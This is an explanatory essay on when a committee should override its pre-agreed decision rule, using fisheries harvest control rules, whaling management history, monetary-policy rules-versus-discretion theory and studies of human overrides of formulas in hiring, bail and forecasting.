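# When a committee should override its pre-agreed decision rule because warning signals conflict

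## Decision rules, annual reviews and what counts as an override

A decision rule is a formula or procedure that a body agrees on before its monitoring data arrive, and then uses to turn those data into an action. Fisheries commissions set catch limits this way, and medical trial committees and bank regulators work with comparable rules. Bodies with such rules commonly meet every year to check whether the agreed action still makes sense. This check becomes difficult when the rule prescribes one action and the indicators conflict. An indicator is a regularly measured quantity that people use as evidence about something they cannot observe directly, such as the number of fish in a sea.

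Suppose a committee sets the yearly catch for a fish population using a rule based on a research survey. The latest survey found far fewer fish than the one before, so the rule prescribes a deep cut, but skippers report catches as good as ever for each day at sea. The survey may have missed fish, or the fleet may have become better at finding the few that remain. The committee can accept the cut or override the rule, which means taking a different action once while the rule stays in force. When should it override the rule, and who should decide? Companies that build advanced AI systems face a similar problem, because some have published policies that tie safeguards to a model's measured capabilities, and those measurements can also conflict. Whether AI monitoring should work like fisheries monitoring depends on how well fisheries monitoring works.

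### A worked harvest control rule

In fisheries management, a stock is a group of animals of one species living in a particular area, and its biomass is their total weight. The total allowable catch (TAC) is the most that fishers may take from the stock in a given period. Managers cannot count the fish, so they rely on indirect evidence. In a research survey, scientists sample the stock the same way each time, independently of the fishing fleet. Catch per unit effort (CPUE), which comes from the fishery's own records, is the amount of fish the fleet catches for a given amount of fishing, such as a day at sea. It can stay high while the stock shrinks if boats get better at finding fish. Rademeyer, Plagányi and Butterworth (2007), in *Tips and tricks in designing management procedures*, list undetected trends in catching efficiency among the errors that designers should plan for.

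A harvest control rule converts an estimate or index of stock size into a catch limit or a fishing rate. A simple one, with biomass B in thousands of tonnes, could run as follows:

- if B is 100 or more, the fleet may take 20% of the biomass;
- if B lies between 20 and 100, the harvest rate is 20% × (B − 20) / 80;
- if B is 20 or less, the fleet may take nothing.

| Biomass (thousand tonnes) | Harvest rate | Allowed catch (thousand tonnes) |
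|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 80 | 15% | 12 |
| 60 | 10% | 6 |
| 40 | 5% | 2 |
| 20 | 0% | 0 |

The catch falls faster than the stock. When biomass drops from 100 to 60, the allowed catch drops by 70%, because the rate halves and applies to a smaller biomass. A disagreement between indicators can therefore make a large difference to the catch. If the survey implies a biomass of 60 and CPUE implies 100, the committee is choosing between a catch of 6 and a catch of 20.

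The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Control Rules*, a fact sheet from an advocacy body, calls this shape a sliding rule, as distinct from rules that move in steps or keep the catch constant. Real rules look much like it, and *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management* (Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues, 2016) describes several. The rule for Northeast Arctic cod, which Norway and Russia manage jointly, set fishing mortality (a standard measure of fishing pressure) at 0.4 when the spawning stock was above 450 thousand tonnes, with a straight-line decline to zero below that. It also averaged the catch over three years and limited year-to-year changes in the catch to 10%.

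The United States rule for Pacific sardine subtracted a cutoff of 150 thousand tonnes from the estimated biomass, took between 5% and 20% of the remainder depending on sea temperature, and multiplied the result by 87%, the share of the stock assumed to be in US waters. With a biomass of 400 thousand tonnes and a fraction of 20%, the result is 43.5 thousand tonnes.

### From bargaining to tested procedures

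Fisheries took the idea of testing such rules in advance from whaling, where bargaining over catch limits had failed and then an untested formula had too. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), founded by treaty in 1946, began with a single overall limit for the Antarctic of 16,000 Blue Whale Units. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Gambell (1993), who was the commission's secretary, writes in *International Management of Whales and Whaling* that the whaling countries insisted on limits that were far too high even as the stocks visibly declined. The Netherlands and Norway walked out in 1959 in a dispute over national quotas, and for the next two seasons the commission set no limit at all. Later, when population scientists had estimated how much whaling the stocks could bear, the whaling countries refused to cut the catch that far,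 and the other members could not vote for a limit much higher than the evidence supported. The commission needed a special meeting in May 1965 to agree on a reduction spread over three years.

The commission then adopted a formula, the New Management Procedure, in 1974 and put it into effect in 1975. The procedure classified each stock by its size relative to the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that whalers could take indefinitely without depleting the stock further. A stock more than 10% below that level received full protection from commercial whaling. For a stock at or above it, catches could reach 90% of the maximum sustainable yield. Gambell recounts that scientists found the yield and the original stock size very hard to estimate, and that each year's new estimates could change the catch limits widely. Because the formula fixed how estimates became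 catch limits, the dispute moved to the estimates, and by the early 1980s the commission's Scientific Committee could hardly agree on any catch limit for a stock that was still open to whaling.

That deadlock helped bring about the commission's 1982 vote to suspend commercial whaling, although the IWC's *The 'moratorium'* also cites differing attitudes to whaling. During the suspension, the scientists changed their approach and tested procedures before choosing one. Working alone or in pairs, they wrote five candidates and ran them all through computer simulations. In 1991 the committee, with a minority dissenting, recommended Justin Cooke's procedure, which needed only past catches and abundance estimates from sighting surveys. It set a catch of zero for any stock below half its original size (the commission raised this threshold to 54%) and a catch rate that rose in a straight line above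 that point. The commission adopted the finished Revised Management Procedure in 1994, according to Goodman's *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* (2017). Members wanted an inspection scheme in place before using the procedure for commercial catches, but by 2006 their talks on that scheme had reached an impasse.

The method still spread to fisheries. Rademeyer and colleagues define a management procedure as a harvest control rule together with the data and calculations it must use, and the whole package must perform well in simulation before anyone adopts it. Scientists who keep the formula but change how they calculate the biomass estimate are therefore no longer using the procedure that passed the test.

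Modellers test the procedure on an operating model, a simulated stock and fishery in which they know the true number of fish. The model generates survey and CPUE data with realistic errors. The procedure sets a TAC from those data alone, the simulated fleet takes its catch, the stock grows or shrinks, and the next year begins. Modellers typically simulate 10 to 20 years and repeat the run a hundred times or more with different random errors. They then compare the average catch, the variation in catch between years and the chance that the stock falls below some threshold.

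Management strategy evaluation means using simulations to compare candidate procedures on many operating models, each a different version of how the stock might really behave, before choosing a procedure. For South African hake, modellers combined two assumptions about natural deaths, three about the mix of species in early catches and four about how well the stock reproduces when it is small, which made 24 operating models. The tested range is the spread of conditions that the simulations cover.

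The procedure does not need a correct picture of the stock at the start. If new data are worse than expected, the next TAC is lower, and the error shrinks over the years. A more realistic model also does not always produce better management. Rademeyer and colleagues cite a comparison for hake off South Africa's west coast in which a simple model outperformed a more detailed one. The detailed model followed random noise in the data, so catch limits fluctuated more, with no gain in catch or safety. A committee that adjusts its TAC in response to each new indicator risks the same result.

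Fisheries also have a history of bargaining, in their case over the total allowable catch (TAC). Butterworth (2005), in *Some positives and negatives of the OMP approach*, describes meetings on South African stocks that dragged on over small changes to data and methods, which reflected noise more than new information about the stocks. When members could not agree, they often left the TAC unchanged, and the eventual response came too late. The working group for west coast rock lobster needed 40 meetings to settle its recommendation in 1996, but four the next year, when a management procedure was in place. Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues (2010), in *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna*, recount that the international commission for that species struggled for almost a decade to agree on a TAC before it began work on a procedure in 2002.

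The lobster figures cover one fishery and come from a leading designer of such procedures. They also leave out the time it takes to develop a procedure, which *Some Lessons from Implementing Management Procedures* (Butterworth, 2008) puts at about 15 months in South Africa. They are still good evidence that a rule cuts the time a committee spends arguing over each year's number, but they don't show that the number is right.

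### The yearly cycle

Each year that a procedure is in force, fleets and survey vessels supply data, and scientists apply the rule to the data exactly as the procedure prescribes. The scientists also review the wider set of indicators, including those the rule does not use. A scientific committee then advises on the catch, and a commission of governments or a minister decides.

Some steps can happen less often than once a year. The southern bluefin tuna commission sets its timetable in its metarules, the pre-agreed rules for handling exceptions. *Consideration of Exceptional Circumstances processes in the IOTC* (Preece, Williams and Hillary, 2021) reports that the commission's scientists check the indicators every year, run the procedure every three years and review the procedure after six years. In two years out of three, the committee therefore calculates no new TAC and only checks whether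 the existing one is still safe.

The yearly check is meant to identify exceptional circumstances, meaning evidence that conditions lie outside the tested range. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's glossary, which Preece and colleagues quote, describes these as circumstances in which "overriding of the output" of a procedure "should be considered". A committee may therefore find exceptional circumstances and still keep the rule's TAC. Butterworth compares a procedure to an autopilot, with the pilot still in the cockpit watching for a serious deviation from course.

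### Applying, overriding, revising and ignoring

A committee *applies* its rule when it takes the action that the rule prescribes, even if that action is unwelcome. Managers did this in April 2015, when they quickly closed the US sardine fishery after the biomass estimate fell below the cutoff. Some rules also contain instructions for foreseeable problems, and a committee that follows them is still applying the rule rather than overriding it. Under the whaling procedure, for example, if more than ten years pass without a new survey, the catch limit falls each year until a survey arrives or the limit reaches zero.

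A committee *overrides* its rule when it departs from the rule's output once but keeps the rule for next time. An override can raise a catch as well as cut it. Norway and Russia set aside the 10% limit on yearly changes to raise the cod catch for 2009. The total allowable catch for 2008 had been 430,000 tonnes, so the limit allowed up to 473,000, which was also the figure in the scientific advice. The two countries agreed on 525,000, a rise of 22%.

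*Revising* the rule means changing what it will prescribe from then on. The managers of Pacific sardine removed sea temperature from their formula in 2011 because a new analysis cast doubt on its link to the number of young fish. That analysis turned out to be flawed, and they restored temperature in 2014, using a better index. Kvamsdal and colleagues describe this as a minor modification, but it shows why a revision should be made more slowly and carefully than an override. An error in an override affects one decision, whereas this error stayed in the formula for three years.

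A committee *ignores* its rule when it keeps the rule formally in force but decides on other grounds, without showing that the rule has become unsuitable. The European Union and Norway agreed on a management plan for North Sea cod in 1999, when the stock was at a record low. From 2001 scientists advised a complete halt to fishing. Fishing continued, in conflict with the plan's own reference points, although nobody had found that the stock was outside the range for which the plan was made. Kvamsdal and colleagues attribute the continued fishing to the ministers who set the catch, each of whom had a national fleet to protect.

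None of the four covers what happens at sea after the decision. For 2005, Norway and Russia set the total allowable catch for cod at 485 thousand tonnes, as scientists had advised, but boats landed an estimated 641 thousand tonnes, including 166 thousand unreported. Fisheries scientists call such a gap implementation error. It can push a stock outside the range in which the rule was tested, giving the committee a reason to consider an override even though it followed the rule.

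Overriding and ignoring a rule are the hardest pair to tell apart, since both produce a catch that differs from the rule's output. The agreed cod TAC was about 5% above the scientific advice in 2008 and 2010 and about 6% above it in 2013, but one cannot tell from these figures alone whether managers overrode the rule or ignored it. The difference lies in what reasons the committee gives and when it gives them. Butterworth would allow a departure only on compelling evidence that it is necessary, under a protocol written in advance, because exceptions otherwise invite the "tinkering" that procedures are meant to prevent. He reports that since the late 1990s South African decision makers had changed a procedure's recommendation only on scientific grounds based on new information.

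## How much discretion to leave the committee

Butterworth would allow a departure only on compelling evidence, which leaves open how strong the evidence must be. If the standard is too low, members go back to bargaining over every year's catch, but if it is too high, they follow the rule into a disaster they can see coming. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly for central banks, which try to keep inflation low without causing unemployment. Psychologists have compared human judgement with formulas for even longer. Their results favour leaving a committee some discretion but making it burdensome to use.

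### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that giving a committee discretion can make matters worse when other people act on what they expect it to do. Their argument assumes competent policymakers acting in good faith, who agree on their goals, know what their actions will do and take the whole future into account. The usual case for discretion is that a committee meeting today knows more than the people who wrote the rule and can still follow the rule if that is best. This reasoning fails when discretion changes what other people expect and therefore how they act.

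One of their examples is a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody build houses. Once houses stand there, protecting them with dams and levees is worth the expense. People would stay away if they believed the government would refuse to protect them. They expect it to give in, so they build, and the army's engineers put up the levees. The government makes the best decision available each time, yet gets the outcome it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this. Economists call the problem *time inconsistency*, meaning that the plan that is best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

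Patents raise the same problem. After someone has invented a product, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, so a government that decided case by case would never protect an invention, and fewer people would invent. Hardly anyone proposes deciding this way. Kydland and Prescott point out that economists instead ask how long a patent should last, which means comparing rules by their effects over many inventions. Fisheries scientists compare management procedures in a similar way, using simulations.

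The formal proof uses two periods. A government takes action g1 in the first period and g2 in the second, while the public makes decisions x1 and x2. Social welfare S depends on all four. Because people look ahead, x1 depends on the g2 that they expect. When the second period arrives, x1 is in the past and cannot change, so a government with discretion chooses the g2 for which

∂S/∂g2 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂g2) = 0.

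The first term is the direct effect of the action on welfare, and the second is its effect through what people do in that period. A government that could bind itself at the start would also count the effect of g2 on people's earlier decisions:

∂S/∂g2 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂g2) + (∂x1/∂g2)[∂S/∂x1 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂x1)] = 0.

The two conditions give the same answer only if the expected g2 does not affect x1, or if changing x1 does not affect welfare. On the flood plain, x1 is the decision to build a house and g2 is the decision to build a levee. People build houses there because they expect a levee, and the houses make society worse off, so the two conditions give different answers.

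Kydland and Prescott then applied the argument to inflation, using a model in which unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expect. Suppose, for illustration, that unemployment, in percent, equals 5 plus expected inflation minus actual inflation, and that the harm to society equals unemployment plus a quarter of inflation squared. If people expect no inflation, the central bank can create 2% inflation, which lowers unemployment to 3% and the total harm from 5 to 4. But people who understand the bank's reasoning will expect 2% inflation. The bank still does best by creating it, but unemployment stays at 5% and the harm is 6. If the bank had been bound to keep inflation at zero, the harm would have been 5.

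How far this argument applies to other committees depends on whether people act on what they expect the committee to decide. Economic planning, in the paper's words, is "a game against rational economic agents" and not a game against nature. A fisheries committee faces both, because boat owners respond to rumours about next year's TAC and fish do not. Owners who expect the committee to soften any deep cut have less reason not to buy another boat. When the stock falls, their debts make the cut more painful, which gives the committee a better reason to soften it. If nobody can gain by anticipating an override, this argument for a strict rule has little force, and the case for one has to rest on how good the committee's judgement is.

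Kydland and Prescott's argument also allows rules that respond to observed conditions, as a harvest control rule does, so the catch or interest rate need not be constant. They object to choosing policy afresh each time. They recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies.

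### Escape clauses

The people who write a rule can provide only for conditions they have thought of. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, considered a central bank that has limited knowledge of the economy's structure and of how likely various shocks are. Such a bank could wait until it had learned enough to write a better rule, but waiting does harm when a rare kind of shock has already arrived. Flood and Isard argue that combining a simple rule, which outsiders can verify, with some discretion is attractive when the delay would be harmful and time inconsistency is also a serious problem. An escape clause is one such combination, in which the bank follows the rule in normal times and may depart from it under extreme conditions.

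The bank may be tempted to call every recession extreme. Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model deals with this by attaching a fixed penalty to the override. In the model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps expected inflation low, but the banker does too little to support the economy after a bad shock. The government therefore keeps the power to override the banker, but incurs the penalty if it does. After a small shock, the penalty is larger than anything the government could gain, so the banker acts freely. After a very large one, the banker knows the government would otherwise step in and changes policy just enough to prevent it, so the government never uses the override.

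Lohmann showed that it is best for the government to face some penalty for overriding the central banker, but a limited one. With no penalty, the government regains full discretion and the time inconsistency problem returns. With an unlimited penalty, the banker will respond too weakly to a catastrophe and nobody will be able to override the decision.

The penalty for overriding the rule must still apply when the government is tempted to override it. A government that can waive the penalty whenever it wishes has only moved the problem of time inconsistency from the central bank to itself. An escape clause can also help cause the emergency it is meant for. Suppose a country fixes its exchange rate but may devalue under severe stress. Traders who expect a devaluation sell the currency, which makes the fixed rate more expensive to defend, and the government may then devalue when it would otherwise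 have held the rate. The country could then have done better with a fixed rate and no escape clause. A committee's criteria for an exception should therefore rest on evidence that the people who want the exception cannot produce themselves.

### A tolerance around the rule's output

The idea of a fixed cost leads to a simple test for a committee. Let r be the catch that the rule prescribes and m the committee's best estimate of the right catch, given all the evidence. The right catch itself is unknown, and v is the variance that remains around the estimate. Suppose that the harm from a wrong catch grows with the square of the error, and that any override costs a fixed amount c. The expected losses are then

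- (r − m)² + v if the committee keeps the rule's output;
- v + c if it overrides the rule and sets the catch at m.

The uncertainty v appears in both lines and cancels out, so the committee should override when (r − m)² > c, that is, when its best estimate differs from the rule's output by more than the square root of c.

If the rule's output is 20 thousand tonnes and the penalty for overriding it is 9, the tolerance is 3. With a best estimate of 22, the rule's output stands because an override would remove a squared error of only 4, less than the penalty. An estimate of 25 justifies an override, since the squared error removed would be 25.

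Now suppose the committee is biased and believes the right catch is 2 thousand tonnes higher than the evidence supports. When the evidence points to 22 thousand tonnes, the members believe the right catch is 24. That is 4 above the rule's catch of 20, so they override the rule and set the catch at 24. This is as far above the right level as 20 was below it, so the committee has taken on the drawbacks of an override without making the catch more accurate.

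| Catch that the evidence supports | Squared error if the rule stands | Unbiased committee | Committee biased upwards by 2 | Squared error with the biased committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | sets 16 | believes 18, keeps 20 | 16 |
| 20 | 0 | keeps 20 | believes 22, keeps 20 | 0 |
| 22 | 4 | keeps 20 | believes 24, sets 24 | 4 |
| 25 | 25 | sets 25 | believes 27, sets 27 | 4 |
| 30 | 100 | sets 30 | believes 32, sets 32 | 4 |

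The biased committee does well when the rule is far too low. When the evidence supports 25 or 30, the committee's error is small compared with the error it corrects. It does harm when the evidence supports a value near the rule's output, because its bias is then at least as large as the correction needed. With evidence for 21.5, for example, the committee would set 23.5 and raise the squared error from 2.25 to 4.

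The tolerance should be at least twice the committee's bias. If the bias is b, an override leaves a squared error of b², so it improves accuracy only where the rule's own error is larger than b. With tolerance t, the committee starts to override upwards when the rule's error is t − b. Overriding at that point doesn't reduce accuracy if t − b is at least b, which means t must be at least 2b. For a bias of 2, the tolerance should be 4 and the penalty for an override 16. Random mistakes in the committee's judgement have a similar effect, because they too replace the rule's error with one of the committee's own.

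A wide tolerance does little harm because small differences contribute little to the total loss. Correcting a difference of 1 removes a squared error of 1, whereas correcting a difference of 10 removes 100. Suppose the yearly differences between the evidence and the rule's output follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A tolerance of 3 would then permit an override in only about 13% of years, but those years account for about 52% of the total squared error. Some tuna managers apply the same reasoning when they rule out small adjustments.

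The table also contains a case that a wider tolerance makes worse. When the evidence supports a catch of only 16, the biased committee leaves the catch at 20 because its members think the rule is nearly right. A committee that tends to err upwards needs a smaller tolerance for cuts than for increases. This may apply to committees whose members are under pressure from their fleets. Tolerances of 1 for cuts and 5 for increases would exactly cancel a known bias of 2. In practice nobody knows the bias that exactly, but its direction is often easy to guess.

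Unequal harm can justify the same asymmetry. Under squared loss, a catch that is 5 too high counts the same as one that is 5 too low, although overfishing can do lasting damage to a stock. If errors on the high side count four times as much, and the committee is fairly sure of its estimate, the tolerance for a cut drops from 3 to 1.5.

The test applies to the best estimate from all the evidence, which is seldom the same as the latest reading of one indicator. Suppose the rule sets a catch of 20, and a new survey is equally reliable, with independent errors. The best estimate is then halfway between the two. If the survey implies a catch of 25, the best estimate is 22.5, which is within the tolerance of 3 around the rule's catch. The survey would have to imply more than 26 to justify an override. A committee that compares the rule with the raw survey will override the rule far too often.

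Part of the cost c is damage that any override does. Fleets learn that lobbying may work, and the committee loses the assurance that came from testing the procedure. A body can also raise c deliberately, for example by requiring a large majority or a published justification. These extra hurdles are worth having only if people with discretion tend to use it badly, which researchers have tested in several fields.

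### The record of people against formulas

The oldest research compares clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the information mentally, with mechanical prediction, in which a formula or a table of past results combines the same information. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in a meta-analysis, covering tasks such as diagnosing illnesses and predicting students' grades. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

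More experienced judges did not close the gap, and people did relatively worse when they had information from interviews. A common reading of this research is that people are good at gathering information but poor at combining it. This should concern a committee whose indicators conflict, because weighing a low survey against a high CPUE requires combining information. If the rule already uses both indicators in fixed proportions, the members' own weighting is unlikely to be better.

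The formulas' average advantage of 10% is modest, though, and many of the studies found little difference between formulas and people. The studies also compared people working without the formula to the formula itself, whereas a committee that may override its rule can see the formula's answer before deciding. In principle, it could accept that answer nearly always and use its own knowledge only when that knowledge is decisive.

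### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, the American psychologist whose 1954 book began the modern comparison of clinical and statistical prediction, also gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. In his example, an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then the professor's doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Nobody should stick with the equation, because the accident is too rare to be included in the formula but its effect is obvious.

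The example works because the doctor has seen the fracture, so it is not in doubt, and the equation does not already include it. A broken leg also leads directly to a night at home, and its effect is large enough to reverse the prediction. A fisheries committee would have a comparable reason to override its rule if engine trouble had kept the survey vessel out of half the survey area, including the grounds where most of the fish usually gather. The low survey result would then have a known cause other than a fall in the stock. A feeling among members that the survey "must have missed the fish" has none of these features.

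In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that people who may depart from an actuarial (roughly, mechanical) formula find too many exceptions, so their mistaken corrections outnumber the good ones. They describe a study by Leli and Filskov in which a decision rule used intelligence tests to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction and classified 83% of new cases correctly. Working from the same data, inexperienced clinicians classified 63% correctly and experienced ones 58%. Other clinicians, who also saw the rule's answer and were free to use or ignore it, scored 68% if inexperienced and 75% if experienced, but they would have done better by copying the answer.

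False exceptions pile up because the rule is suitable in most years. Suppose the rule is unsuitable in one year out of 20, and the committee recognises nine out of ten such years but raises a false alarm in 20% of ordinary years. It then overrides the rule correctly in 4.5% of years and wrongly in 19%, so fewer than one override in five is right. If the committee could reduce its false alarms to 2% of ordinary years, about 70% of its overrides would be right. Stricter criteria for declaring an exception therefore improve the record far more than getting better at spotting real exceptions, since the committee already recognises nine out of ten of them.

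### What people do with the power to override

Studies from workplaces and courts show what happens when people can reject a formula's recommendation. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for one kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that graded applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the grades but could still hire whomever they liked. After the test was introduced, 445 managers made 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants.

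Turnover was the firms' main problem. The median worker stayed only 99 days, several weeks of which were often paid training. The test helped predict how long workers would stay. Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one did. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for the grades of the applicants they had to choose from. These managers should have ended up with better workers if managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed.

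The managers might have been looking for productive workers rather than loyal ones. The researchers also had data on output per hour for some of the firms, and found no sign that exceptions raised it. However, their data do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. The researchers also did not assign discretion at random, and some managers may have faced unusually weak green applicants. They tried to allow for both problems, but they were still comparing managers who chose how often to overrule the test.

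Bail decisions, in which a US judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial, allow a cleaner comparison because courts assign judges to defendants almost at random. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, then recommends release or detention. Judges often override its recommendations in both directions.

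A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct, and this may reflect a preference for leniency more than poor judgement. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But because judges released different shares of similar defendants, the researchers could estimate these missing outcomes by extrapolating from the more lenient judges.

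Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by picking their overrides at random. The remaining 10%, who did better than the algorithm, had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode it about as often, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

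The good judges stood out by using information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. A committee that has just seen a neighbouring stock collapse could easily make the same mistake.

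The 10% show that a person and a formula together can do better than the formula alone. But an institution has to be able to identify those people. Neither years of service nor confidence in overriding would have identified them. Angelova and colleagues could do so only by analysing the outcomes of many past cases. The medical research they cite is mixed. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Yet doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

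Two further bail studies bear on whether a higher cost of overriding improves decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation that fits her results is that judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if the defendant reoffends. The extra blame they risk by departing from it would then work much like the cost c.

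Public scrutiny can also raise the personal penalty for overriding, without improving decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a contested election, judges who were up for election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct hardly changed. Fear of blame reduces the number of overrides without necessarily removing the bad ones. The penalty in the squared-loss model works better because it depends only on the act of overriding, so a large enough error in the rule will always outweigh it.

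### Size, direction and novelty

Unlike bail and hiring decisions, which are mostly yes or no, sales forecasts can show whether small departures from a rule do worse than large ones. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In each company, software forecast demand for a product and planners could adjust the forecast. The researchers compared both versions with actual sales.

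The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies, the most favourable evidence for discretion among these studies. The benefit came mainly from large adjustments, while small ones often made the forecast worse. A likely reason is that planners made large changes when they knew of something definite, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when they merely felt that the number looked wrong. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went the wrong way, which suggests optimism about sales. The pattern is the same as for the committee with the upward bias, whose large corrections help despite the bias while its small upward ones do not.

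Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested overrides in a field experiment with a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool chose which products to stock, and the company's merchants could overrule it. Their overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% overall. They reduced profits for mature products but increased them for products whose sales were still growing, for which the tool had little history to work with.

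This result gives a committee a more useful guide than the overall loss of 6%. The tool was less reliable for newer products because it had less relevant data, so the merchants' knowledge of cars and customers mattered more by comparison, even though their judgment was no better. The evidence comes from a single company, where a bad choice meant only an unsold part. Still, it supports the idea that permission to override should depend on how much current conditions differ from those in which the formula has proved reliable.

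### Rare decisions and slow feedback

A fisheries commission can draw only limited lessons from these decision makers. Judges and planners handle many cases, and the outcome of each becomes known within months or a few years. A commission may face one serious override decision in a decade. If its overrides were right 60% of the time, researchers would need about 190 of them to distinguish that record reliably from a coin toss by the usual statistical standards, which would take nearly two centuries even at one override a year.

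Even the outcome of a single override is hard to judge, because nobody sees what the stock would have done under the rule's catch. The bail researchers could estimate the missing outcomes because many judges decided similar cases, but each stock has only one commission. If the members halve the catch and the stock recovers, they may have saved it, or they may have given up a year's income for fish that would have recovered anyway. Young fish can also take years to appear in the catch, and by then the water temperature and the fishing fleet may have changed.

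The studies mostly concern people who decide alone. A committee can do better than its members by averaging their estimates, which reduces independent mistakes. If nine members make independent mistakes with a standard deviation of 3, the average of their estimates has a standard deviation of only 1. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all nine share, so a shared upward bias of 2 remains at 2. Members who have read the same papers and heard the same complaints from industry will share many of their mistakes, so averaging helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

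The hiring test and the bail algorithm also came from large numbers of earlier cases, whereas a management procedure rests on simulations that may have left out something important. The record of people against formulas is therefore a poor guide to new conditions, in which the procedure may do no better than the committee. A procedure also corrects part of its error when the next data arrive, which a bail algorithm cannot do for a defendant it has already released. When conditions are like those in the simulations, this correction is another reason to leave small errors alone.

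Judges and managers made too many exceptions despite plenty of practice and fairly quick feedback. A committee with little of either has fewer chances to discover its own errors, and the lack of evidence that its judgement is worse than theirs doesn't show that it is better. The reason to leave the committee some discretion is that the rule may fail badly in conditions where it hasn't been tested. The committee needs to know where those conditions begin to use that discretion well.

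## Setting the range in which the rule can be trusted

To judge where a decision rule can be trusted, fisheries scientists compare real data with data from the simulations they used to choose the rule. The International Seafood Sustainability Foundation's glossary entry *Exceptional circumstances* uses the term mainly for cases where monitoring data fall outside the simulated range.

### Computing the range

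Suppose modellers have ten operating models of a stock and run each one 100 times under the rule. This gives 1,000 simulated survey results for each future year. To find the 95% interval for year five, the modellers sort that year's results and discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25. Discarding 50 at each end instead gives the 90% interval.

The modellers repeat this for every indicator and every year, then keep the intervals on file. In year five, the committee checks whether the actual survey result lies within the 95% interval for that year. If the interval runs from 60 to 150, a result of 70 is inside it, even if the survey stood at 120 the year before.

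The simulated results must include the measurement error of a real survey. Otherwise the interval is too narrow, and ordinary noise pushes real results outside it. The interval also depends on the rule, because the rule sets catches and catches affect the stock. A committee that revises its rule therefore needs new intervals.

A survey result inside the interval, such as 62, may still come from a stock in serious trouble. A procedure may pass its tests with a small chance of depleting the stock, and the 1,000 runs include those in which it does. But the models can produce this kind of trouble, and the rule should respond to it by cutting the catch.

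Modellers usually compute the intervals from a *reference set* of the operating models they consider most plausible, and they use the same set to choose the procedure. They then run *robustness tests* to check that the procedure does not fail badly under less likely but serious possibilities, such as a decade in which only half the usual number of young fish survive. A survey result can therefore fall outside the interval and still resemble the results of a robustness test. If the procedure kept the stock safe in that test, the committee has less reason to override the rule than if no model had produced anything similar.

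An interval that combines several models can include results that are unlikely under all of them. If one model predicts survey results around 100 and another around 160, each with a standard deviation of 10, the combined 95% interval runs from about 84 to 176. It includes 130, even though 130 is three standard deviations from both predictions.

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) faced this choice with Greenland halibut, a flatfish for which it adopted a procedure in 2010. Its scientists had two families of operating models, built on different methods of estimating the stock. NAFO's *Report of the SC Ad Hoc Working Group on Exceptional Circumstances* (2012) recommended combining the results within each family but keeping the two families apart. A survey result or catch outside the 90% interval of either family would count as exceptional circumstances. The two outside experts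 the group consulted disagreed about whether to combine the models at all, but both opposed refitting every model each year because this would take more work than an ordinary stock assessment and defeat one purpose of having a procedure.

*A Check of Operating Model Predictions from the Viewpoint of Implementation* (Takahashi and Itoh, 2025) reports a yearly check for southern bluefin tuna. It compares the latest data with 95% intervals, most of them projected from the reference set in 2019. The CPUE figure for 2024 "barely lies within" its interval, and the other data lie inside theirs. The paper finds no conclusive evidence of exceptional circumstances and recommends keeping the TAC of 20,647 tonnes for 2026.

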